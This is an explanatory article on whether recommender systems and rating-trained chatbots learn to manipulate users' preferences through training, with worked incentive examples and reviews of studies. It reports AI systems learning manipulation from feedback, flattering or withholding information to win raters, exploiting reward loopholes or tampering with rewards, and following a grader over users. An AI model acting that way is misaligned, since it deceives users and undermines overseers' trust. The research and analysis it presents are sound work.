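# Whether AI systems learn to manipulate human preferences without being designed to

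## What it means for a system to manipulate preferences without being designed to

Much of what people watch, read and buy online reaches them through software that companies train to raise a metric such as clicks, star ratings or minutes spent. The software can do this by learning what people like and giving them more of it. In principle, it can also do this by changing what people like or by exploiting a weakness that keeps them clicking. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy ask whether trained systems learn to change preferences or exploit weaknesses when no engineer told them to, and whether they can discover techniques of influence that no engineer supplied.

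Suppose a video service trains its software only to maximize watch time. The software picks a video, records how many minutes the viewer watches, and adjusts itself so that picks that led to more minutes become more likely. Nothing in this procedure accounts for the viewer's interests. One good way to increase watch time might be to start the viewer on a very long series, an example Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. People who have put hours into a series tend to continue because of the time already spent, whether or not they still enjoy it. The software could learn to exploit this tendency, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy, without containing any description of it.

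YouTube once came fairly close to this pure case. In its 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company explained that its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks and would now favour those that increase the time people spend watching.

### How the software learns

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees next. Many recommenders estimate from past records what a person, and people with similar records, will click or watch, and they show the items with the highest estimates. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, without labelled right answers. The software acts, receives a score (the reward), and does more of whatever earned a higher score.

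Whether training rewards a system for changing a viewer's preferences depends largely on how far into the future it counts viewing time. Suppose a viewer watches twenty minutes of recipes every evening. A crime serial would hold the same viewer for only ten minutes an evening at first, but for sixty from the fourth evening on. Short-horizon training, which counts only the next response, favours recipes every time, because twenty minutes is more than ten. Long-horizon training over ten evenings favours the serial, which yields 450 minutes against 200 for recipes. Viewing time alone doesn't show whether the viewer has come to enjoy the serial or watches it compulsively.

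A system with a short horizon may still manipulate preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender can make a user addicted in one step, but it can be rewarded immediately for showing an enraging headline. They add that engineers may push a short-horizon system towards long-run influence if they keep retraining and retuning it and keep whichever version earns the company the most money.

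### Preferences and how they shift

A preference is what a person would choose or value among options. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that economists usually infer preferences from choices, survey researchers ask people to state them, and psychologists also record liking and disliking. Each measure can mislead. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Someone may keep watching a video only because they have already spent time on it, so long watch time doesn't always mean they like it. The paper also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it, without adding assumptions about what rational behaviour would be. Researchers therefore can't tell from a platform's logs alone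 whether it satisfied a user's preference or exploited a lapse in their rationality.

A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences, whether good or bad, caused by what a system shows or says. Such shifts are common, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology research on them. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The paper also distinguishes layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. A two-week craving for a crime serial and a change in political values are both preference shifts, but evidence that a system caused the first kind is weak evidence that it can cause the second.

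A shift in preferences is not wrong in itself. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and a person might ask a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics. Franklin and colleagues would judge a shift partly by people's meta-preferences (what they would prefer to prefer) and partly by whether people accept how the new preference came about.

### Persuasion and manipulation

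*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as the umbrella term for influence on belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents the facts. Real conversations mix the two. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

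The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition covers hidden manipulation but misses some open forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes in its 2026 revision that nagging and guilt trips are hard not to notice, yet most people call both manipulative. Philosophers have defined manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and some doubt that any definition will cover every case. For trained systems, a workable definition is influence that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness in judgement.

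Carroll and colleagues characterise AI manipulation through four features on which definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer their own definition.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its score in training. It may still not have learned to do so, because it may lack the data, the capacity or enough training. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they find it hard to say whether people must be unaware that a system is operating, of how it decides, or of how its makers trained it. Most users of a feed know little about any of these.

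If manipulation must cause harm, identifying it requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison is always political. To say that a news feed damaged its readers' views, someone must say what those views would have become under an alternative, which could be a feed in date order, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all. Requiring harm also excludes influence that many people would still call manipulative, such as a default on a form that raises organ donation through inertia.

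Many definitions of manipulation between people require intent, but a recommender has no obvious equivalent. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this does not imply that the system has a mind or moral status, and does not excuse its designers. Intent in this sense is still hard to measure, because the formal definitions they review depend on what the system's model of the world predicts and which outcomes it ranks highest, and in many trained systems an engineer cannot simply look these up. But a definition without intent would count some accidents as manipulation, since a recommender that is still trying out picks at random will occasionally do something covert, harmful and rewarding by chance.

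The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in a Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, that what matters is whether influence is non-accidental, and that a technical function can make influence non-accidental even if nobody intends it. He gives YouTube's recommender as an example. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar behavioural test, which changes how a system's actions affect people and checks whether the system adapts to keep its influence. On either approach, the useful question about a trained system is whether its influence persists because training rewarded it.

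El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation only by an output's likely effect on a person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and shares some of its authors, but it refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The researchers then count manipulative cues in a model's messages, which they can do without settling what the model intended.

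### Framing

Framing means changing a choice by describing the same options differently. In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described in terms of lives lost.

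| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Lives lost | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, since 400 people die if 200 of 600 live. Each gamble also saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each additional life saved or lost matters slightly less to people than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

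The framing effect has held up, but at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that across more than forty studies of similar problems, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original study. The effect disappeared in an experiment by Druckman that described the sure option both ways at once, as 200 saved and 400 dead. The review also finds little evidence that wording a message in terms of gains or losses makes it more persuasive, for example in campaigns on cancer prevention. Arguments about AI therefore need to specify which choices they concern, because framing strongly affects some and hardly affects others. They also need to distinguish choices from preferences, since framing can change a choice without changing any lasting preference.

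Whether framing is manipulation is disputed. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or at least mention one before the other. Some defenders of such nudges conclude from this that choosing the more effective wording cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle anyone to bump a rival out of the door on purpose. A recommender or chatbot also has to choose an order and a wording. The closest it comes to acting on purpose is being trained to keep a wording because that wording influenced people.

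### What "not designed to" can mean

The phrase covers three situations that call for different evidence.

The video service's engineers wanted people to watch for more minutes. Any influence on those people arose as a means to that goal, and nobody chose it as a goal in itself.

In other cases, people set the goal of influence and leave the techniques to the system. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues give a language model the covert aim of moving a participant towards one side of an issue. They do not direct it to use manipulative cues, and they instruct it not to invent misinformation or deceive. If the model still plays on guilt or fear, it is pursuing an aim people gave it by a method they did not specify.

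A system can also influence people without being rewarded for it. A feed sorted by date, for example, changes what its readers believe because news informs them. Such side effects can matter a great deal to the people affected, but they are not evidence that a system has learned to manipulate. From outside, they can be hard to distinguish from influence that is rewarded. When a viewer's clicks become easier to predict, the software may have learned the viewer's tastes or changed them, or the tastes may have changed for other reasons.

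### Where a technique comes from

A system can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, without anyone designing it to. Training that rewards user approval reinforces any behavior that wins approval. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on training language models to optimize for user feedback, reports that strategic manipulation emerged when the objective was simply to get a thumbs-up.

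A language model can also learn manipulative techniques from the human text it is trained on. Novels contain many scenes of people manipulating one another, and Carroll and colleagues note that such passages are difficult to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models may reproduce strategies learned from their training data without explicit instruction.

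In other cases, people create the variants and the system only selects among them. In a 2012 post, YouTube joked about "cleavage thumbnails" as a product of its old click-driven suggestions. People made those thumbnails, and the suggestion system rewarded them because they drew clicks.

Both origins can easily contribute to the same behavior. For example, a model may learn the guilt trip from fiction, and training on ratings may then make it more frequent. But the distinction matters a great deal when asking whether machines discover influence techniques for themselves. The disease problem is so widely discussed that a language model's training data very probably included it, so a model that frames a choice in terms of losses may only be repeating that text. A program trained only on choices and scores could not have copied the technique from text.

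### Four conditions

For a system in public use to manipulate preferences because of its training, though nobody designed it to, four things must hold together:

1. People can be moved: what the system shows or says can change what they choose or value.
2. The objective pays for moving them, so that the system scores higher by changing people than by leaving them as they are.
3. Training can find the way, given the data, the time and the range of actions the system has.
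4. Companies train real systems like that.

Experiments with human participants test whether people can be influenced, and research on framing shows that they can be in some choices. Theoretical work examines which behaviors an objective rewards. A proof can establish that a system has an incentive to manipulate, but it cannot show that the system would act on it, because no system is run. Simulated recommenders and training experiments on language models test whether systems learn to manipulate through training. Their main weakness is that they use a program in place of a real user, and the program may be far easier to influence than a person. Experiments that train on real people's choices avoid this weakness, but they are usually small or short.

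How companies train their systems is the hardest thing to establish from outside, because most popular platforms keep their recommenders secret and a company that found manipulation in its own product would have little reason to publish it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term measures, partly to get rid of clickbait, and that this could allow slower influence that is harder to detect. The measures have also moved beyond watch time alone. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges partly through viewer surveys, shares and likes. These signals are closer than watch time to what viewers would endorse, but they are still gameable feedback, because a system can win approval in ways that do not serve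 the person giving it.

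## Why maximising clicks or approval can reward changing the user

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like. It can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and then show them items they are very likely to click. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so such software would get more clicks by making its users more extreme. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage. The person asking accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubts that any system does it now.

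Whether an objective rewards such changes is a matter of arithmetic, which anyone can do on paper before a system exists.

### Predictable users and easily satisfied users

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* raises two related concerns. One is that social media algorithms learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". The other is that AI systems change people's preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". A system can gain from either change without the other, though people often treat the two as the same.

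Suppose a reader wants politics on half of all evenings and sport on the other half, and the software cannot predict which. The reader clicks a story that suits the evening's mood with probability 0.8 and any other story with probability 0.2, so the average click rate is 0.5 whatever the software shows. If the reader loses interest in politics and wants sport every evening, the software can show only sport and the click rate rises to 0.8. The reader is no more likely to click a sport story than they were before on evenings when they wanted sport. The whole gain comes from their preference becoming predictable.

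If the software could detect the reader's mood from the start, it would already average 0.8, and making the reader more predictable would not raise that average. It could still gain if the reader came to want something they clicked with probability 0.95. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes produce more engagement than others: a platform may have more content that suits them, and strong tastes lead to more engagement than weak ones. Neither reason depends on the software guessing badly. So as recommenders get better at detecting people's current tastes, the reward for making people predictable should shrink, while the reward for making them easy to satisfy remains.

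Making users more predictable does not by itself help a system that maximises clicks, since a person who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable. Predictability matters more when the system is scored on accuracy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that scores well by correctly predicting what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. For example, it could drive away people who are hard to predict. A system rewarded for total clicks has less reason to do that, because people who leave stop clicking.

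### A worked example with two items

Suppose a system shows a user one of two items at each step. The user clicks item A with probability 0.5 whenever it appears. They click item B with probability 0.4 the first time it appears, but seeing it once makes them like it more, and they click it with probability 0.9 after that.

A system that counts only the next click shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, so the user never sees B or acquires the taste for it. A system that counts two steps shows B, because showing B twice gives 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected clicks and showing A twice gives 1.0. Over ten steps, the totals are 8.5 for B and 5.0 for A. Only the number of steps counted differs between these cases, since the items and the user are the same.

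Reinforcement learning often has no fixed last step. Instead, it multiplies each later reward by a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With g at 0.9, a click at the next step is worth 0.9 of a click now, and a click at the step after that is worth 0.81. Always showing A is then worth

0.5 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 0.5/(1 − g),

and always showing B is worth

0.4 + 0.9 × (g + g² + …) = 0.4 + 0.9g/(1 − g).

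B is the better choice when the second value exceeds the first. Multiplying both by (1 − g) gives 0.4 − 0.4g + 0.9g > 0.5, which simplifies to 0.5g > 0.1, or g > 0.2. The first showing of B loses a tenth of a click, and every later step gains four tenths. A system that weights the next click at only a quarter of the present one would therefore do better by changing the user.

The threshold is this low because the user changes so fast. If B had to be shown ten times at 0.4 before the user's taste changed, the condition would become g¹⁰ > 0.2, so g would have to exceed about 0.85. With a hundred showings, it would have to exceed about 0.98. A system benefits from changing someone's tastes slowly only if it gives a lot of weight to the distant future.

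Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplified model, a person has two possible sets of preferences, the system can switch the person from the first to the second but never back, and the system's actions have no random effects. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best long-run average without it, then every optimal strategy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost by switching is a fixed amount, while the extra reward accumulates at every later step and eventually exceeds it. In the two-item example, the long-run average is 0.9 after the switch and 0.5 without it.

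The proof depends on the reward at each step coming from the person as they are at that step, which is also how clicks work. In the same paper's example, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad of it afterwards. The system loses 100 points for the first piece of conspiracy content, because the original Bob judges it, and gains 100 for every later piece, because the new Bob does. If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best strategy is always to convert him. If the original Bob scored every step, the system would not convert him.

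A longer horizon can also remove a reward for influence, so no choice of horizon is safe in general. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that maximises reward over one step shows clickbait every time, but doing so lowers the total reward over many steps.

### Influence as a side effect

If the user in the example instead clicks B with probability 0.55 from the start, a system that counts only the next click shows B, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. The user's probability of clicking B then rises to 0.9, as before, but this doesn't add to the system's score, which counts only the first click. The system would also have shown B to someone whose tastes couldn't change.

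| B's starting probability | Steps counted | Best item to show | Does the user change? | Does the change raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | A | No | No |
| 0.4 | 2 | B | Yes | Yes |
| 0.55 | 1 | B | Yes | No |
| 0.55 | 2 | B | Yes | Yes |

The user changes in three of the four cases, but the change is the reason for showing B in only one of them, where B starts at 0.4 and the system counts two steps. When B starts at 0.55 and the system counts two steps, the change raises the score from 1.10 to 1.45. The system would show B even without the change, because 1.10 is higher than the 1.00 it would get from A.

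Real feeds raise the same difficulty. One person replying to the forum question asked whether training would still select a recommender that showed a lot of extreme political content if that content did not make anyone more predictable. They guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. If they are right, a study could find that a feed promotes extreme content and that its users become more extreme, without showing that training rewarded the change in users.

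Researchers disagree about whether to use the word "incentive" for such cases. By the definition in Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal strategy leaves people's preferences different from what they would have been had the system done nothing. That covers the one-step system that shows B at 0.55. A narrower definition excludes that system because it counts only cases where the system gains through the change. The broad definition is useful to someone who wants to protect users from any shift in preferences, whatever its cause. The narrow one is more informative about whether training teaches systems to manipulate people, because training favours changing preferences only when the change itself raises the score.

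### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the narrower definition into a test that needs no numbers. The test starts with a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what in a decision. The diagram has one kind of node for the system's decision, another for its utility (the score it tries to maximise), and a third for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows may not form a loop.

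For a news feed, the diagram has five nodes:

1. the user's original opinions;
2. the software's model of those opinions;
3. the posts it decides to show;
4. the user's opinions after seeing them;
5. the user's clicks, which are the utility.

The user's original opinions affect the model, which influences the choice of posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect the clicks.

The test is whether a directed path, meaning a route that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through a given node to the utility. If such a path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, the system can have an incentive to control those opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the opinions is a means to a higher score. The system has no such incentive for the user's original opinions. They affect clicks, so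 the system would gain if it could set them, but no arrow leads to them from the posts.

The method did not at first require that the system be able to influence the variable. An earlier version, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), asked only whether a system would benefit from being able to set it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no means of doing so.

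The exact definition behind the drawing compares two expected scores. The first is the expected score of an optimal strategy. The second is the expected score of the same actions if the user held the opinions they would have had if the system had acted differently. The system has a control incentive over the user's opinions if, for every optimal strategy, some alternative action makes the two scores differ.

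In the two-item example, suppose the system maximises clicks over two steps and the user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking B. The optimal strategy is to show B twice, which yields 1.3 expected clicks. If the user instead kept the tastes of someone who had seen only A, showing B twice would yield 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Because the first score is higher, the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes. If the system maximises clicks over only one step and the chance of clicking B starts at 0.55, both calculations give 0.55, so it has no such incentive.

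The proof of the test shows that without a path, the decision cannot affect the utility through the opinion, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, some choice of numbers will always create an incentive, for example one that makes each variable on the path copy the one before it. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. If one showing raised the user's chance of clicking B only from 0.4 to 0.42, the arrows would be the same, but the system would show A forever and have no incentive to change the user.

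A control incentive can also be an incentive to keep something as it is. In the clickbait example, a system scored over many steps has a control incentive over the user's trust because its score would fall if that trust collapsed, so it avoids showing clickbait. If a system's actions affect its score through the user's state of mind, that is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the objective may reward the system for not changing the user.

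Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that someone has to know which arrows to draw. That is hard to know for feeds. The arrow from opinions to clicks is fairly safe, but drawing the arrow from posts to opinions means assuming that feeds change what people think or want, which is a question for experiments.

### A feed and a chatbot that users rate

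For a feed, the result of the test depends mostly on what the company counts. If the score is clicks over a month, a post shown on the first day can affect hundreds of later clicks by changing the user's opinions. If the score is the click on a single post, only changes that happen before the click matter, such as anger at a headline. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

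Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about whether content affects opinions, but they can choose an objective that the changed opinions do not affect. Several researchers have since developed this approach. Carey and colleagues also warn that an objective might ignore a user's opinions but depend on a proxy for them, such as mood. If the two change together, a system that influences the user's mood will also change their opinions.

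For a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, the reply is the decision and the rating is the utility. The reply affects the rating through the user's state of mind after reading it: what they now believe, how they feel about themselves, and how much they trust the answer. This causal path exists even if training considers each reply separately.

*MONA* (2025), a paper about training agents that do not plan for reward beyond their current step, applies the same test to a sequence of actions. It proves that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The short-sighted agent has one only over the next state and the rewards for the current step. For a chatbot, the next state includes how the user feels when pressing thumbs-up. Short-sighted training would therefore remove the reward for making someone dependent over many conversations,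 but not the reward for flattering them now.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues see a related problem in the usual way of training language models from human ratings. Raters compare replies after reading them, so a reply can influence the rater before it is judged. They argue that unless developers take special measures, training may push a model to win raters over by any available means, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving information out.

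An AI system can win approval without changing what users want. A user may rate a flattering reply highly and still have the same goals and tastes the next day. When a system is trained on ratings of single replies, its direct incentive is to win a favourable judgement of each reply, so the ratings can be gamed. Training starts to reward lasting changes to a user's preferences when later approval also counts, for instance if a company trains on whether people come back the following week.

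### From incentive to behaviour

A trained system may never act on an incentive. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly and assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A recommender that knows only which items similar people clicked may not represent how a person's tastes develop.

Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions that people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the trained system actually does it. Suppose a company wants as many clicks as possible over ten steps, and B starts at 0.4. The incentive to change the user is present, but it is revealed only to a learner that counts all ten steps,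 not to one that counts only the next click. Even the learner that counts all ten may not pursue it, because predicting how people change is too hard or because it finds easier ways to raise the score.

What a system learns can also differ from what its training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a recommender trained to maximise monthly clicks might learn to show popular items and learn nothing about changing tastes. But this habit could still change people. In the two-item example, a recommender that had only learned to show B would transform the user without having any representation of the user's tastes.

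This weakens the objection, because training can reinforce a habit without the system understanding why it works. *Physics of RL*, a forum post that presents a simplified model of reinforcement learning, assumes that any pattern of reasoning that accompanies high reward becomes more common during training. The same should hold for patterns of recommendation. If users who saw B early later clicked more over the period that counts towards the reward, training will favour showing B early.

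Some evidence suggests that as training continues, models increasingly do what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI on versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from several stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions followed the grader more. The researchers had expected this, because following the grader earns high reward under almost any objective. The result covers a single run of a language model, and the study did not test whether the model would change anyone's preferences. Still, it is harder to assume after this result that heavily trained systems will fail to act on what their objective rewards.

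The person who posed the forum question had a more practical doubt, which was that making people more predictable is hard, so noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any benefit. The point about noise is weak for a large platform. Telling a click rate of 51% from one of 50% takes roughly 39,000 users in each group by the usual statistical standards, and the biggest platforms have more than a billion users. The point is stronger when the effect appears weeks later, after thousands of other recommendations, because the software must then work out which recommendation caused the effect.

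The larger gain from serving existing tastes rules out influence only when the system must choose between serving tastes and changing them. In the original example it must, for one step, because showing B means giving up a tenth of a click. When B starts at 0.55, the same recommendation both serves the user's existing taste and changes it.

### Finding a sequence that pays

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the system has tried, and a way of changing people that eventually increases reward may begin with a long period of lower reward. In the version of the example where users need ten showings of B to acquire the taste, suppose the ten must be consecutive. A system that normally shows A and tries B at random one time in ten has a one in ten billion chance of producing such a run from any given starting point. From shorter runs, it learns only that B does worse than A. Even a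 platform with a billion users and ten recommendations a day each would produce about one complete run a day, which is far too few to learn from.

The difficulty comes mostly from assuming that nothing happens until the tenth showing. If each showing of B instead raised the user's chance of clicking it by 0.05, and the taste did not fade, three showings would raise that chance from 0.40 to 0.55. If the system tried B at random once in every ten recommendations, a typical user would reach that point after about thirty recommendations. From then on, B is a better choice than A even for a system that counts only the next click. If the system also tracks that user's click rate, it will keep showing B until the taste is as strong as it can get. A system can therefore change people without planning ahead and without an incentive to change them.

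Language models start from a huge amount of human text rather than from random actions, which gives them a further advantage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, put language models in four training games with built-in loopholes, such as a score that only approximated the real goal or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning aimed at getting reward can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are varied enough.

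Researchers put loopholes in the four games for models to find, and exploiting a scoring rule is not the same as changing a person over months. Still, the games and the arithmetic suggest that a system's failure to explore protects people best when influence is slow, brings no early reward and is absent from the training data. It offers little protection against flattery or outrage, which are rewarded immediately. Researchers can test the cases in between with simulated recommenders, because they can give a simulated user any pattern of change they like.

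### Influence or better service

People may also click more because the software serves them better. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of an experiment at Netflix, includes a model in which each viewer has one title that suits them best. A weak recommender often suggests a popular title instead, while a more accurate one picks the viewer's best match more often. Viewers are more likely to watch a title when the service recommends it, so recommending the best match raises the share of people who watch anything, without changing anyone's tastes.

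Yet even in this model, more viewing does not clearly mean better service. Some of the increase comes from viewers who, without a recommendation, would rather do something else than watch any title. They are better off if the recommendation saves them a tedious search, but may not be if they watch only because it was on the screen when they sat down.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) observe that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms. They trace the problem to the assumption that what users do reveals what they want, and argue that it is more fundamental than any one company's incentives. If they are right, engagement can rise while service gets worse, even if users' preferences haven't changed.

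Clicks can also change because people learn something. The forum question gives the example of software introducing someone to a new YouTube channel. The software has an incentive to do this because the person may then click the channel's later videos, but they may have wanted that sort of channel all along. In the two-item example, the click-maximiser gains equally whether the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 happened because the user acquired a new taste or because they discovered that B was good.

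A real change in taste may also fit a person's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they prefer. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. They conclude that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from manipulative ones. Kanwal and Tran would also consider how large and fast a change is compared with what would have happened otherwise, especially if it leaves the person worse off.

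Carroll, Foote and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by keeping the mathematical structure of the Bob example and changing only the story. They find that the same influence can then seem desirable. Item B could likewise be a gambling stream or a series of piano lessons. The probabilities, the threshold of 0.2 and the diagram would be identical, so a system trained on clicks would have the same reason to show either.

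## Simulated recommender systems that learn to shift their users' tastes

A system might never learn to change people even if its objective rewards it for doing so. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups investigated whether systems do learn this, either by training them with simulated users or by working out mathematically what would happen. Unlike with real people, researchers know simulated users' tastes exactly at every step, and can run the same user again with a different recommender to see which changes the recommender caused. But the researchers also have to write the rule by which tastes change, and every result depends on that rule.

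### Tastes that drift under any recommender

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with a level of interest in each of 100 items. The chance of a click was 50% at an interest level of zero and about 88% at a level of 2. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five items. Clicking an item raised or lowered the user's interest in it by up to 0.01, depending on the item, and seeing it without clicking moved interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. For items where a click raised interest, each click made the next one more likely.

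The team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind compared five recommenders. One chose items at random. Two learned from clicks, using standard methods for weighing proven items against untried ones. The fourth had exact data on the user's current interests and showed the five items that ranked highest. The fifth had data on how strongly each item reinforced itself and showed the five with the strongest effect, which maximises clicks in the long run.

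The user's interests moved away from their starting point under all five recommenders, fastest by far under the one that maximised long-run clicks and slowest under the random one. With every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. This happened even with the recommender that did no planning and simply showed current favourites.

Adding a little noise to the recommender that showed current favourites made users' interests shift faster, because the recommender came across items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The best remedy the team found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate.

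A simulated recommender can shift its users' tastes purely as a side effect, so a better test for learned manipulation compares recommenders that differ only in whether they can gain from the shift.

### Short-sighted learners that act on a long-term incentive

Krueger and colleagues compared training methods in this way to find out which ones reveal an incentive to a learner that is supposed to ignore it. They built two "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of a single property. The tests are simple enough that a learner will almost certainly act on any incentive its training reveals, so a lack of data or capacity cannot explain a failure to act.

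One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. Cooperating is like showing someone an item they do not yet like to get clicks later. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

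In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers, for which the best guess is always zero. A guess above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time, so the program can reduce its later errors by guessing badly now.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and tunes them along the way. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Failures were most common in large populations with short intervals.

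Each learner still adjusted only to its current reward. But a learner that had cooperated on earlier steps was in a better position when the method compared scores, so the method was more likely to copy it. Selection therefore spread a habit of acting for future reward that no learner would have acquired by itself. The researchers had changed only the training procedure, not the reward. Carroll and colleagues warn about the repeated retuning of commercial recommenders, which is a slower form of the same selection.

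Learners also failed when the method copied them after every step, a result that a longer time horizon cannot explain. The researchers attribute it to a misleading correlation. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Cooperating then looks better, even though defecting would bring a higher reward after either move.

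Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, can make this mistake without any population. A short-sighted Q-learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs after the researchers fixed the starting position and gave the learner one artificial memory of a defection that went badly. Without those changes, it always learned to defect.

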